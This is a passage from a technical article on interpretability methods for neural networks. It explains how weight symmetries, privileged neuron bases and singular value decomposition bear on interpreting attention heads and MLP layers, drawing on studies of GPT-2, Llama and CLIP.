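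In a transformer with 110 million weights, Wang and Wang counted more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions (independent ways to change the weights without changing the function). A typical model of this size has 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Each head allows 64 × 64 = 4,096 independent changes to its queries and keys and another 4,096 to its values, for a total of 12 × 12 × 2 × 4,096 = 1,179,648. Their count treats each layer separately, so it leaves out rotations of the residual stream, which change all the layers together.

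### A worked example in an attention head

Suppose a head works with only two dimensions, and we write activations as rows. The head multiplies the current token's vector x by W_Q to get a query, and an earlier token's vector y by W_K to get a key. The score is the dot product of the query and key, so the query-key matrix is W_QW_Kᵀ.

Let W_Q and W_K both be the identity matrix, so the query equals its input (x₁, x₂), the key equals its input (y₁, y₂) and the score is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and replace W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K A⁻ᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse.

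| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of W_Q | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Columns of W_K | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Query | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₁ + x₂) |
| Key | (y₁, y₂) | (y₁ − y₂, y₂) |
| W_QW_Kᵀ | identity | identity |

The new score is x₁(y₁ − y₂) + (x₁ + x₂)y₂, which simplifies to x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. For x = (2, 1) and y = (1, 3), both versions give 5.

Each column of W_Q is a direction that the head reads from the residual stream, but interpreting the columns one at a time can give different accounts of the same head, depending only on A. An analyst would conclude from the first version that the head compares the tokens' first coordinates and then their second coordinates, and from the second version that it looks for a contrast between the earlier token's two coordinates. The singular values of W_Q also change, from 1 and 1 to about 1.62 and 0.62.

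If we multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix A and W_Kᵀ by A⁻¹, the product W_QW_Kᵀ stays the same because A and its inverse cancel. The same applies to a head's value and output matrices. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that we can change the coordinates of the values and undo the change in the output matrix. So researchers can justify interpreting a head's query-key product and its value-output product, but not single columns of the individual matrices, because those columns change with the coordinates.

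Researchers must still decide how to break a product of weight matrices into interpretable parts. They often use singular value decomposition, though this requires choosing a scale.

### Rankings that change when the function does not

Kim's experiments show how much damage ignoring these symmetries can do. Researchers often rank the importance of a network's parts by the size of their gradients, which measure how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. But if we multiply a head's query weights by c and divide its key weights by c, the gradient of the query weights shrinks by a factor of c and the gradient of the key weights grows by c. If the squared sizes of the two gradients were a and b, their sum becomes a/c² + bc². This sum has no upper limit, so we can rank any head above any other. Kim proved that rewriting the weights in this way can produce any ranking of the heads, provided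 that none of the gradients is zero.

Kim rescaled the heads of trained models in this way, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and recomputed the rankings. Across 66 tests on models that classify text, typically only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim took two rescaled versions of a model that classifies a text's sentiment as positive or negative, and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two sets of removed heads differed in four places. One pruned model was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would achieve.

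Rescaling can affect an interpretation even when the researcher hasn't rescaled the model. In the eight public models that Kim checked, the query and key weights were already slightly out of balance, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Some compression tools also routinely rescale or rotate weights, and people who download the resulting model may not know. Rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings that Kim tried.

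Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. Kim found that the rankings stayed the same when they ablated each head and measured the effect, or when they balanced the sizes of the paired matrices before taking gradients. Balancing makes the comparison between heads fair, but it doesn't determine the individual columns, because if A is a rotation, it changes every column while leaving the overall size of both matrices the same.

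### Rotary position encoding

In LLaMA, Qwen and many other current models, a head has less freedom than the example suggests because these models use rotary position encoding. This method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Only the difference between the query's and key's angles affects their dot product, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

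A change of coordinates now has to preserve the score at every distance between tokens. In the worked example, if the tokens are far enough apart to produce a quarter turn, then for x = (2, 1) and y = (1, 3) the original matrices give a score of −5 and the rewritten ones give −12. The change of coordinates has altered the function, so this A is no longer a symmetry.

Wang and Wang showed that the usual form of rotary encoding leaves only the freedom to rotate and rescale each pair of dimensions separately. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free choices from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing models, uses the freedom to rotate a head's values but not the freedom in its queries and keys, because too little of the latter remains to be useful.

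The narrower symmetry gives researchers more to interpret. Each pair of columns rotates at its own rate, so researchers can meaningfully ask what a head compares with its fast-rotating pairs and what it compares with its slow ones. A single column within a pair is still arbitrary. The query-key product also becomes a family of matrices, one for each distance between tokens. Multiplying W_Q by W_Kᵀ directly gives only the matrix for distance zero. Rotary encoding doesn't affect the value-output product.

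### Why the nonlinearity singles out neurons

An MLP layer's neurons have much less freedom than a head's internal coordinates, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. They output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Adjusting the surrounding weights generally can't undo this difference.

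*GaugeQuant* faces the same obstacle. In principle, we can rotate an MLP layer's activations after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in the writing matrix. But the nonlinearity prevents us from fully absorbing the first rotation into the reading matrix, so the model would need extra computation every time it ran. The remaining rewritings, renumbering and rescaling, never mix one neuron with another.

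Arora and colleagues, following Elhage and colleagues (2021), call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. The architecture treats these axes differently from other directions, which makes features more likely to line up with them. The toy networks that compressed five features into two dimensions show one reason why. They used ReLU to remove false readings, and ReLU can do that for one feature at a time only if each feature has its own coordinate. This gives researchers a second reason to choose some units over others. They can prefer neurons to arbitrary mixes of neurons without looking at what the neurons respond to.

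### Outlier channels in the residual stream

By the same reasoning, the residual stream shouldn't have a privileged basis, so large values should be spread fairly evenly over its coordinates. Trained transformers instead tend to have outlier channels, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest.

Several studies have traced these channels to Adam, the method that most researchers use to train transformers. Plain gradient descent changes all the weights in proportion to their gradients. Adam also divides each weight's change by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) calls Adam a diagonal method because it treats every weight separately. Adam's steps therefore depend on the choice of axes. For example, if the gradient is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) whichever axes we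 use, but Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we first rotate the axes so that one of them points along the gradient, Adam's first step follows the gradient instead.

*S2D* (2026) summarises the evidence. Excess kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate, and is zero for a normal distribution. It rose above 100 in models trained with Adam but stayed much lower in models trained with plain gradient descent. When researchers rotated the axes that Adam worked in, so that they no longer matched the model's own, the outliers disappeared and performance didn't suffer. Making Adam adapt less to each weight also reduced the outliers.

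So a rule such as "Interpret the largest coordinates of the residual stream" would largely pick out traces of the training method. Later layers in the finished model may still rely on these outlier channels, even though another training run could have done without them, and only an ablation would show whether they do. The outliers also qualify the first argument, about what symmetry rules out. Adam treats the weights inside attention heads separately too, so the columns of W_Q may also carry traces of training. These traces could interest someone who studies how training works, but the head's scores don't depend on them.

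### The case against neurons

Researchers already knew about the privileged basis when they turned away from neurons. In 2020 a team that included Cammarata published a circuit from InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is the most natural unit of the calculation but not a natural unit for human understanding. They scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, researchers on a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure.

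Shone and Dunlap identify two further objections from this period. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers would have no common coordinates. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also appeared to involve many neurons at once.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe neurons as polysemantic because each contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. They prefer to break the neurons down into learned features and study the virtual weights between those features.

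### Neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues questioned the belief that a task involves too many neurons to make a manageable circuit, which was one of the reasons for abandoning neurons. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, in which the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The test has four kinds of sentence, including harder ones like "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, the researchers chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated it on 40 others.

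To choose a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs, then took the units with the largest contributions. They compared several kinds of unit, including MLP neurons, the coordinates of an MLP layer's output and SAE features. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation. They calculated:

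faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is the difference between the two verbs' scores when only the named part is left intact. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged out and 3.6 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula with the circuit averaged out and everything else intact. A good circuit has faithfulness near 1. Its completeness is near 0, because removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour.

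Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP layers' output coordinates, which earlier studies had used when they compared "neurons" with SAE features. These outputs belong to the residual stream, and the researchers suggest that its lack of a privileged basis explains the difference. This is plausible, but each layer also has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates, which could affect circuit size too. Randomly rotating the neuron activations before choosing a circuit would test the explanation more directly.

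When they first estimated contributions with integrated gradients, neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features. They then switched to RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation for the input in question. They used RelP only to choose the units, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. With about 200 neurons (the abstract gives roughly 10²), faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect, and neurons needed circuits no larger than SAE features did. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the method counts a neuron separately at each token position, so 200 is a very small share.

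The neurons also did well when the researchers chose circuits from single sentences instead of pairs. The number of connections was harder to reduce. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 10% of the possible connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

Sparsity shows only that the model can do this task with few neurons, not that each of the 200 has a clear meaning. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task. When inneratom-ai measured predictions on general text, larger models needed more neurons per token.

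In a second study, Arora and colleagues examined meaning using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, their method found 257 neurons with large contributions. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, changed the answer to the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are good evidence about the 23 neurons but weaker evidence about the other 234, because the researchers chose the 23 for their descriptions.

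### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata argues that most neurons can be understood individually. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which he calls poles. This fits the symmetry of gated neurons, because flipping a neuron's sign only swaps its poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and another 2–4% aren't yet understood.

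These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. Cammarata also describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this process recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of what looks like polysemanticity. Someone who hadn't seen the neuron's job grow during training might list two unrelated jobs. Raters who treat more offshoots as related will count more neurons as having one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the percentages as a rough guide. They can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a different model, tool and standard.

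He also returned to InceptionV1's car and dog circuit, in which a combination of dog neurons supposedly hid the car. He now says that the car was visible in those neurons' activations, but that no later neuron reads the combination. When he retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. According to MIT Technology Review, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), he believes the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

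The same article quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can know a neuron's main function without knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

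Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, tried to define a neuron's "job" more precisely. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, instead of asking whether the texts that activate it share a theme. They then grouped similar cases into what they call modes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A few had several, including a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "tornado" mode. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

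They also tested the neurons' written descriptions. Using only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, and even features of random networks have scored well on tests of explanations. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones a model predicted from the description. This undid 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible replacement would have. That result is more persuasive because it depends on what the neuron does in the network as well as on what activates it.

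Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to translate its output into concepts, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

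In the researchers' samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. That is a share of occasions, so it doesn't imply that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, and never add both at once. The researchers also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which counters the concern that layers have no common coordinates.

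Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well for steering a model's behaviour as methods that need training.

### What the architecture cannot guarantee

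A network has a privileged basis even before training, because its neurons apply the same nonlinear function whether their weights are random or trained. The argument from architecture therefore applies equally well to a network that has learned nothing. We can use it to identify where meaning might be found, but not to establish that any is there.

The nonlinearity also doesn't prevent a neuron from having several meanings. A neuron whose reading weights add together a "cat" direction and a "car" direction will be active for either, and its axis is just as privileged as any other neuron's. If cats and cars seldom appear together and later layers can use other neurons to distinguish them, training may put little pressure on the network to separate them. How often this happens has to be measured, and the studies by Cammarata, Tigges and Shone suggest that it is less common in recent language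 models than researchers believed in 2023.

The opposite problem, a mechanism that needs several neurons, is easier to demonstrate. In the layer that computes x² with ten neurons, every neuron has an exact meaning. The fourth, for instance, measures how far x exceeds 3. But no single neuron computes x², because the output weights must combine all ten to produce it. A mechanism can also be spread over several attention heads.

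Factual recall seems to work this way in real models. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons were interpretable, since they generally represented concepts related to the fact, but no single neuron stored it. Arora and colleagues likewise needed groups of neurons to explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin, and they formed those groups by hand. They list the lack of a principled way to cluster neurons as a main limitation of their method.

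## Ranking directions by singular value

Multiplying a head's value and output matrices together removes the dependence on the head's internal coordinates, but the product still contains infinitely many directions. Researchers can choose among them by using singular value decomposition (SVD) and inspecting the 10 or 50 read–write pairs with the largest singular values. This rule is easy to state, needs no input data and works on any matrix. However, a pair with a large singular value is not necessarily important to the network, because importance also depends on which inputs the matrix receives and what later layers do with its output.

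### How the decomposition works

The SVD of a matrix W is

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a read direction, each u is a write direction, and each σ is a strength called a singular value, which is never negative. All the directions have length 1. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions. Given an input x, we can follow what the matrix does one pair at a time:

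1. Take the dot product v·x.
2. Multiply the result by σ.
3. Add that amount of u to the output.

The first pair comes from the input of length 1 that W turns into the longest output. That input is v₁, the length of the output is σ₁, and the direction of the output is u₁. Repeating the search among inputs at right angles to v₁ gives the second pair, and so on.

The matrix with outputs 3a + b and a + 3b, which two analysts described differently in the cat and dog example, has two pairs of read and write directions. In the first pair, both directions are (1, 1)/√2 and the strength is 4. In the second, both are (1, −1)/√2 and the strength is 2. For a = b = 1, the first pair contributes (4, 4) and the second contributes nothing. SVD therefore gives the second analyst's description, in terms of sums and differences. SVD uses only the four weights, so it gives this description whether or not any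 later layer uses a sum. The read and write directions are the same here only because the matrix is symmetric, and in trained networks they usually differ.

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared weights. Here 4² + 2² = 20, which equals 9 + 1 + 1 + 9, so the first pair accounts for 80% of the total. Keeping only that pair gives a matrix with 2 in every position. Measured by the sum of squared errors in the weights, this is the closest approximation to the original that a single read–write pair can give. In general, the strongest k pairs give the closest approximation possible with k pairs.

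### Why choose the strongest directions

A matrix affects the rest of the network only through its output. For an input of a given length, the output is longest when the input points along the first read direction. If inputs pointed in all directions equally often, each pair's average contribution to the squared length of the output would be proportional to σ². The top few pairs could then account for most of what the matrix does.

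The rule is also consistent with the main symmetries of a transformer. If we rotate the residual stream, the singular vectors of a value-output product rotate with it and the singular values stay the same. Changes to the head's internal coordinates cancel in the product, so differently written versions of the same head give the same directions.

### Word lists from GPT-2

The researchers who estimated in 2022 how long it would take to label GPT-2 medium also ran an early large test of this rule. They decomposed the heads' value-output products and the MLP layers' reading and writing matrices. A singular vector in the residual stream has as many dimensions as a token's vector, so they could multiply it by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. They then looked for a shared theme among the highest-scoring tokens.

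In later layers, the researchers judged about 70–80% of the top 50 directions highly interpretable. One head in layer 22 had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Each direction has two ends, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged. The two ends sometimes had opposite meanings, such as fire and ice.

The method worked less well elsewhere. A head's first direction, the strongest, usually listed only very common or very rare tokens. From later layers to earlier ones, the lists gradually lost their themes, and most were uninterpretable by about layer 5. Query-key products also gave poor results, which the researchers attributed to these products handling syntax more than subject matter.

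As a control, the researchers applied the same procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes, so the themes in the lists from trained matrices are probably not due to chance. But the control doesn't test whether singular vectors are more interpretable than other directions in the same matrix. For instance, if a head's 50 strongest directions all concern places, random mixes of them might also produce lists of places. Comparing the singular vectors with such mixes would show whether SVD had found particular directions or only the subspace the head writes to.

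It is also unclear how a direction's rank relates to its interpretability. When the researchers labelled 40 directions in each MLP reading matrix by hand, the first was generally uninterpretable, the middle ones were the clearest, and later ones became less clear again. When GPT-3 labelled the first 30 directions in three sizes of GPT-2, about 70–80% were interpretable at every rank. The researchers called this difference a major inconsistency. Automatic labelling and projection onto the vocabulary both have biases. The researchers used singular values to choose which directions to examine, but neither set of labels shows that directions with larger singular values are easier to interpret.

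They also tested a few directions by removing them. In a sentence that called for the word "fire", deleting the "fire" direction from one head in layer 22 lowered that word's probability much more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting the "ice" direction raised it. These tests are better evidence than a word list because they show how a direction affects the model's behaviour. The effects were specific but small, and removing a direction from a single head or MLP layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour.

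*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) applies SVD to the output matrix itself in newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B. The write directions of this matrix are already lists of token scores, so they need no further projection. The paper reports groups of related tokens in these lists and uses them to infer what the training data contained. That inference doesn't depend much on whether the model treats each direction as a unit.

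### Near-equal singular values

When two singular values are equal, the SVD doesn't uniquely determine their directions. Any two perpendicular directions in the same plane will do, as long as we rotate the read and write directions together. When the values are close but not equal, the directions are determined, but a tiny change in the weights can rotate them by a large angle.

Consider this matrix:

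| | |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 |

If the two entries of 0.01 were zero, the singular vectors would lie along the axes. The 0.01s rotate them by about 32 degrees. (For a symmetric matrix like this one, the angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01 / (10 − 9.99) = 2.) These entries are a thousandth the size of the main entries and barely change the matrix's output, but someone who interpreted the first singular vector would describe a substantially different mix of the two inputs.

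How far the vectors turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values. If the second large entry had been 5 instead of 9.99, the same change of 0.01 would have turned the vectors by about a tenth of a degree. Readers of the 2022 study raised this problem about the heads in GPT-2. One thought that nearly all the values in the published plot for a head were either about 10 or about 0, in which case the individual directions would mean little. Another suspected that the plot's scale hid a few values much larger than the rest.

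The plane containing two directions with similar singular values stays nearly fixed even when the directions themselves change, so researchers can still interpret a group of such directions as a whole. Publishing the singular values next to the labels would let readers see the gaps between them.

### The effect of rescaling

SVD measures the lengths of vectors, so its results depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose the matrix from the cat and dog example is the reading matrix of a layer with two ReLU neurons, one reading (3, 1) and the other (1, 3). The strongest read direction is an equal mix of the two inputs. Doubling the first neuron's reading weights and halving its writing weights leaves the layer's function unchanged, but the strongest read direction becomes about two parts of the first input to one of the second. With a factor of ten instead of two, it is within half a degree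 of the first neuron's reading direction. We can make either neuron determine the top-ranked direction by choosing the scale.

The singular vectors also depend on whether a researcher folds the normalisation layer's gains into the next matrix. Folding them in is easier to defend for a matrix that reads from the residual stream, since the gains rescale the stream before the matrix acts on it. After folding, only rotations and an overall change of scale preserve the normalisation step, and neither changes the order of the singular values. This gives some justification for using ordinary lengths in the residual stream, but not among ReLU neurons, where each neuron's scale is arbitrary.

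### More features than directions

An SVD returns at most as many pairs of singular vectors as the matrix's rank, which is its number of independent directions. For a head in GPT-2 medium, the rank is at most 64. If the head handles 200 features in superposition, at least 136 of them can't have a singular vector of their own.

In the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the five directions are spread evenly around a circle. If all five have the same strength, the matrix that writes them has two singular values, both about 1.58. Because they are equal, the decomposition can use any perpendicular pair of write directions. Even if one direction happened to match a feature, the other would be 18 degrees away from the nearest feature. The decomposition reproduces the matrix exactly, but researchers can't tell from it how many features there are or where they lie.

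SVD's directions must be perpendicular, which causes problems even when there are enough dimensions for every feature. Suppose a matrix reads two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart and writes each to its own perpendicular output with strength 1. SVD returns the sum of the two features with strength 1.22 and their difference with strength 0.71. These directions are stable because the gap between their strengths is wide, but neither is one of the original features. Some readers of the 2022 study suggested using sparse coding instead, which can return more directions than there are dimensions, and others suggested a factorisation that allows only positive numbers.

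Heads may have less of this problem than larger matrices, because a head has few dimensions and may specialise in a small group of features that interfere little with one another. For this reason, one reader of the 2022 study predicted that value-output products would give clearer directions than MLP matrices, and that the token vectors would be least clear. The researchers did find that MLP layers covered more unrelated topics, though the themes in MLP layers continued further down the ranking.

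### Strength on the inputs that occur

A singular value measures the response to an input of length 1 along the read direction, but such inputs may be rare. Suppose one pair of read and write directions has a singular value of 5, but typical activations have a component of only 0.1 along its read direction, so it usually contributes 0.5 to the output. Another pair has a singular value of 1, but typical activations have a component of 4 along its read direction, so it usually contributes 4. Ranking by singular value puts the first pair above the second, which is the wrong order for a researcher who wants to know what the layer usually does.

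This matters in practice because a few outlier channels in trained transformers can have values far larger than the rest. Researchers could correct for it by multiplying each singular value by the typical size of v·x over a sample of text. But the ranking would then require data, and a direction that is rare in the sample but important when it appears would rank lower. An auditor looking for a behaviour that ordinary text never triggers might reasonably prefer the uncorrected ranking.

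### Comparing weights with random noise

The choice of 10 or 50 directions is arbitrary. Researchers can set a less arbitrary cut-off using random matrix theory, which describes matrices of random numbers. They can then inspect only the directions whose singular values pure noise would be unlikely to produce.

Weights are random before training. For a large matrix with n rows and m columns, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that nearly all the singular values lie between

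s|√n − √m| and s(√n + √m).

A random 768 × 3,072 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 has singular values between about 0.55 and 1.66. In a trained matrix with the same size and standard deviation, a singular value of 3 would be strong evidence that training had added something, but a value of 1.5 would not, even though it might well be among the top 50. The 768 values in the range are only about 0.0014 apart on average, so small changes to the weights can greatly change the corresponding directions.

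Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested how much of a trained network still looks random. They studied image classifiers, from small ones they trained themselves to the public models AlexNet and VGG19. For each singular vector, they checked whether its entries could have come from a normal distribution, as a random vector's would. They couldn't rule this out for most vectors, and the clearest exceptions belonged to the largest singular values. The spacing between neighbouring singular values also matched the predictions for random matrices.

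The boundary between noise and signal is less clear in practice. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney found one in smaller and older networks. In the state-of-the-art networks of the time, they found instead that large singular values became gradually rarer, following a power law. Thamm and colleagues disputed the power law, which statistical tests rejected in six of eight further cases. They regard the fitted exponent as a rough way to compare spectra.

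The noise level after training is also unknown, so researchers have to estimate it from the weights. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared two ways to do this on small image classifiers. In one layer of AlexNet with 4,096 singular values, 10 were above the noise by either method. In the first layer of another network, with 1,024 singular values, 226 were above it by one method and 260 by the other. When the researchers removed everything below the cut-off from all layers of a third network, its accuracy was 76.3% with either method. But someone interpreting every direction above the cut-off in the second network's first layer would have 34 more to explain with one method than with the other.

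A direction above the cut-off is still partly noise. Nishikawa and colleagues added two patterns, with strengths of 3 and 2, to random matrices whose singular values reached about 1.7. The matching singular vectors were about 14 and 22 degrees away from the true patterns. Weaker patterns can disappear. According to the theorem the researchers used, a pattern in the 768 × 3,072 example needs a strength of about 0.78 to produce a singular value above the noise.

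Products of matrices need a different baseline, because a head's query-key product is the product of two random matrices even before training. The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* derives the spectrum expected from random query and key matrices and supplements the theory with simulations. It treats any departure from this baseline as a sign of learned structure. This may be too generous, since side effects of training, such as a penalty that shrinks the weights, can also change the spectrum.

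### Removing different parts of the spectrum

If the rule is right, removing the singular values outside the noise range should reduce a network's performance more than removing those inside it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow tested this on transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024). They sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410m by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all the query matrices, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

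Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did serious damage for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing each lower-ranked tenth did steadily less damage. The attention layers' output matrices were less sensitive overall, which fits the finding that their singular values stayed close to the noise range in most of the layers the researchers examined.

In the MLP matrices, importance didn't simply increase with singular value. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt the model more than removing groups from the middle. These matrices aren't square, so the noise range starts well above zero. Training had pushed some singular values below that range and others above it. Researchers who inspect only the top 50 would miss the low ones, which they could include by inspecting everything outside the noise range.

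A direction with a small singular value can matter because the inputs along it are large. If activations typically have a component of 6 along a read direction whose singular value is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 to the output. Staats and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation when they compared the read directions with the main directions of variation in the activations entering each layer. The two matched unusually well for the largest and smallest singular values and poorly for those in between. This match alone could reflect only structure in the text, but the removal experiment shows that the model uses these directions.

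Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, also complicates the ranking. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of its singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy on the task, but removing them afterward lowered it sharply. According to the abstract of the final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are safe to remove.

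*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025), by contrast, reports that fine-tuning mainly increases the top singular values and leaves the rest largely unchanged. Both findings could be right, because a small singular value can keep its size while its singular vectors change direction or while other layers come to depend on it. Decomposing the change in the weights is a more direct way to study fine-tuning than decomposing the final weights.

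Singular values inside the noise range can also matter. Thamm and colleagues trained an image classifier in a way that barely changed its weights, so the spectrum of the layer they studied still looked random. The classifier was right 50.4% of the time on a ten-category task, compared with 55.2% for a normally trained version. When they replaced that layer's trained weights with its original random ones, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The layer had therefore learned something useful that didn't show in its spectrum.

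In a further experiment, Staats and colleagues froze the first two layers of a network at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. The network reached 46% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed enough of the frozen layers' singular values to cut their sum by 80%. The same treatment lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had learned to rely on the details of their random output. The noise cut-off can therefore identify some of what training changed, but not everything that the finished network uses.

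### Attention heads in CLIP

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied SVD to CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors in a shared space. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), was applied to the 16 heads in each of the last four layers of CLIP's image network. After folding in the normalisation weights, they decomposed each head's value-output product into 64 pairs of singular vectors, 4,096 in total.

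To describe a write direction, they moved it into the shared space and approximated it with phrases from a dictionary of about 1.35 million entries. Their procedure picks the closest phrase first, then adds phrases that account for what is left and also resemble those already chosen. For one head, the phrases for the strongest direction included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another head's strongest direction concerned the colour red. In these examples, at least, the strongest direction has a clear theme, unlike in GPT-2.

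A language model rated the sets of phrases as coherent, but the procedure had already favoured phrases that resemble one another. A more demanding test replaced the singular vectors in the last layer with their phrase-based approximations. CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before, so the phrases preserved most of the information needed for this task.

The most striking result concerns Waterbirds, a set of pictures that places birds against misleading backgrounds, such as a land bird over water. The researchers had a language model pick out the directions whose phrases related to backgrounds or locations, and set their singular values to zero:

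| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control removed the same number of singular values, so the gain came from which ones were removed. This is good evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate. It is weaker evidence that SVD is a good way to divide up a head, because the control used other singular vectors and didn't test other ways to split the matrix. It also doesn't support ranking directions by singular value, since the researchers considered all 64 directions in every head and chose among them by their descriptions.

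Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening directions relevant to a task improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three image datasets. Suppressing directions linked to unsafe content increased how often unsafe text retrieved safe results from 29.3% to only 29.5%, while a model trained for this purpose reached 46.3%.

Gentile and colleagues describe the method as data-free, which is nearly true. The decomposition uses only weights, but placing directions in the shared space requires subtracting an average computed from a large collection of images. They acknowledge that a write direction's contribution depends on how well the inputs match its read direction and on where the head attends. The descriptions were less accurate and coherent in earlier layers. This may be partly because the projection into the shared space is designed for the last layer's output, and partly because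 the dictionary contains few words for simple visual patterns.

### Layers without an elementwise nonlinearity

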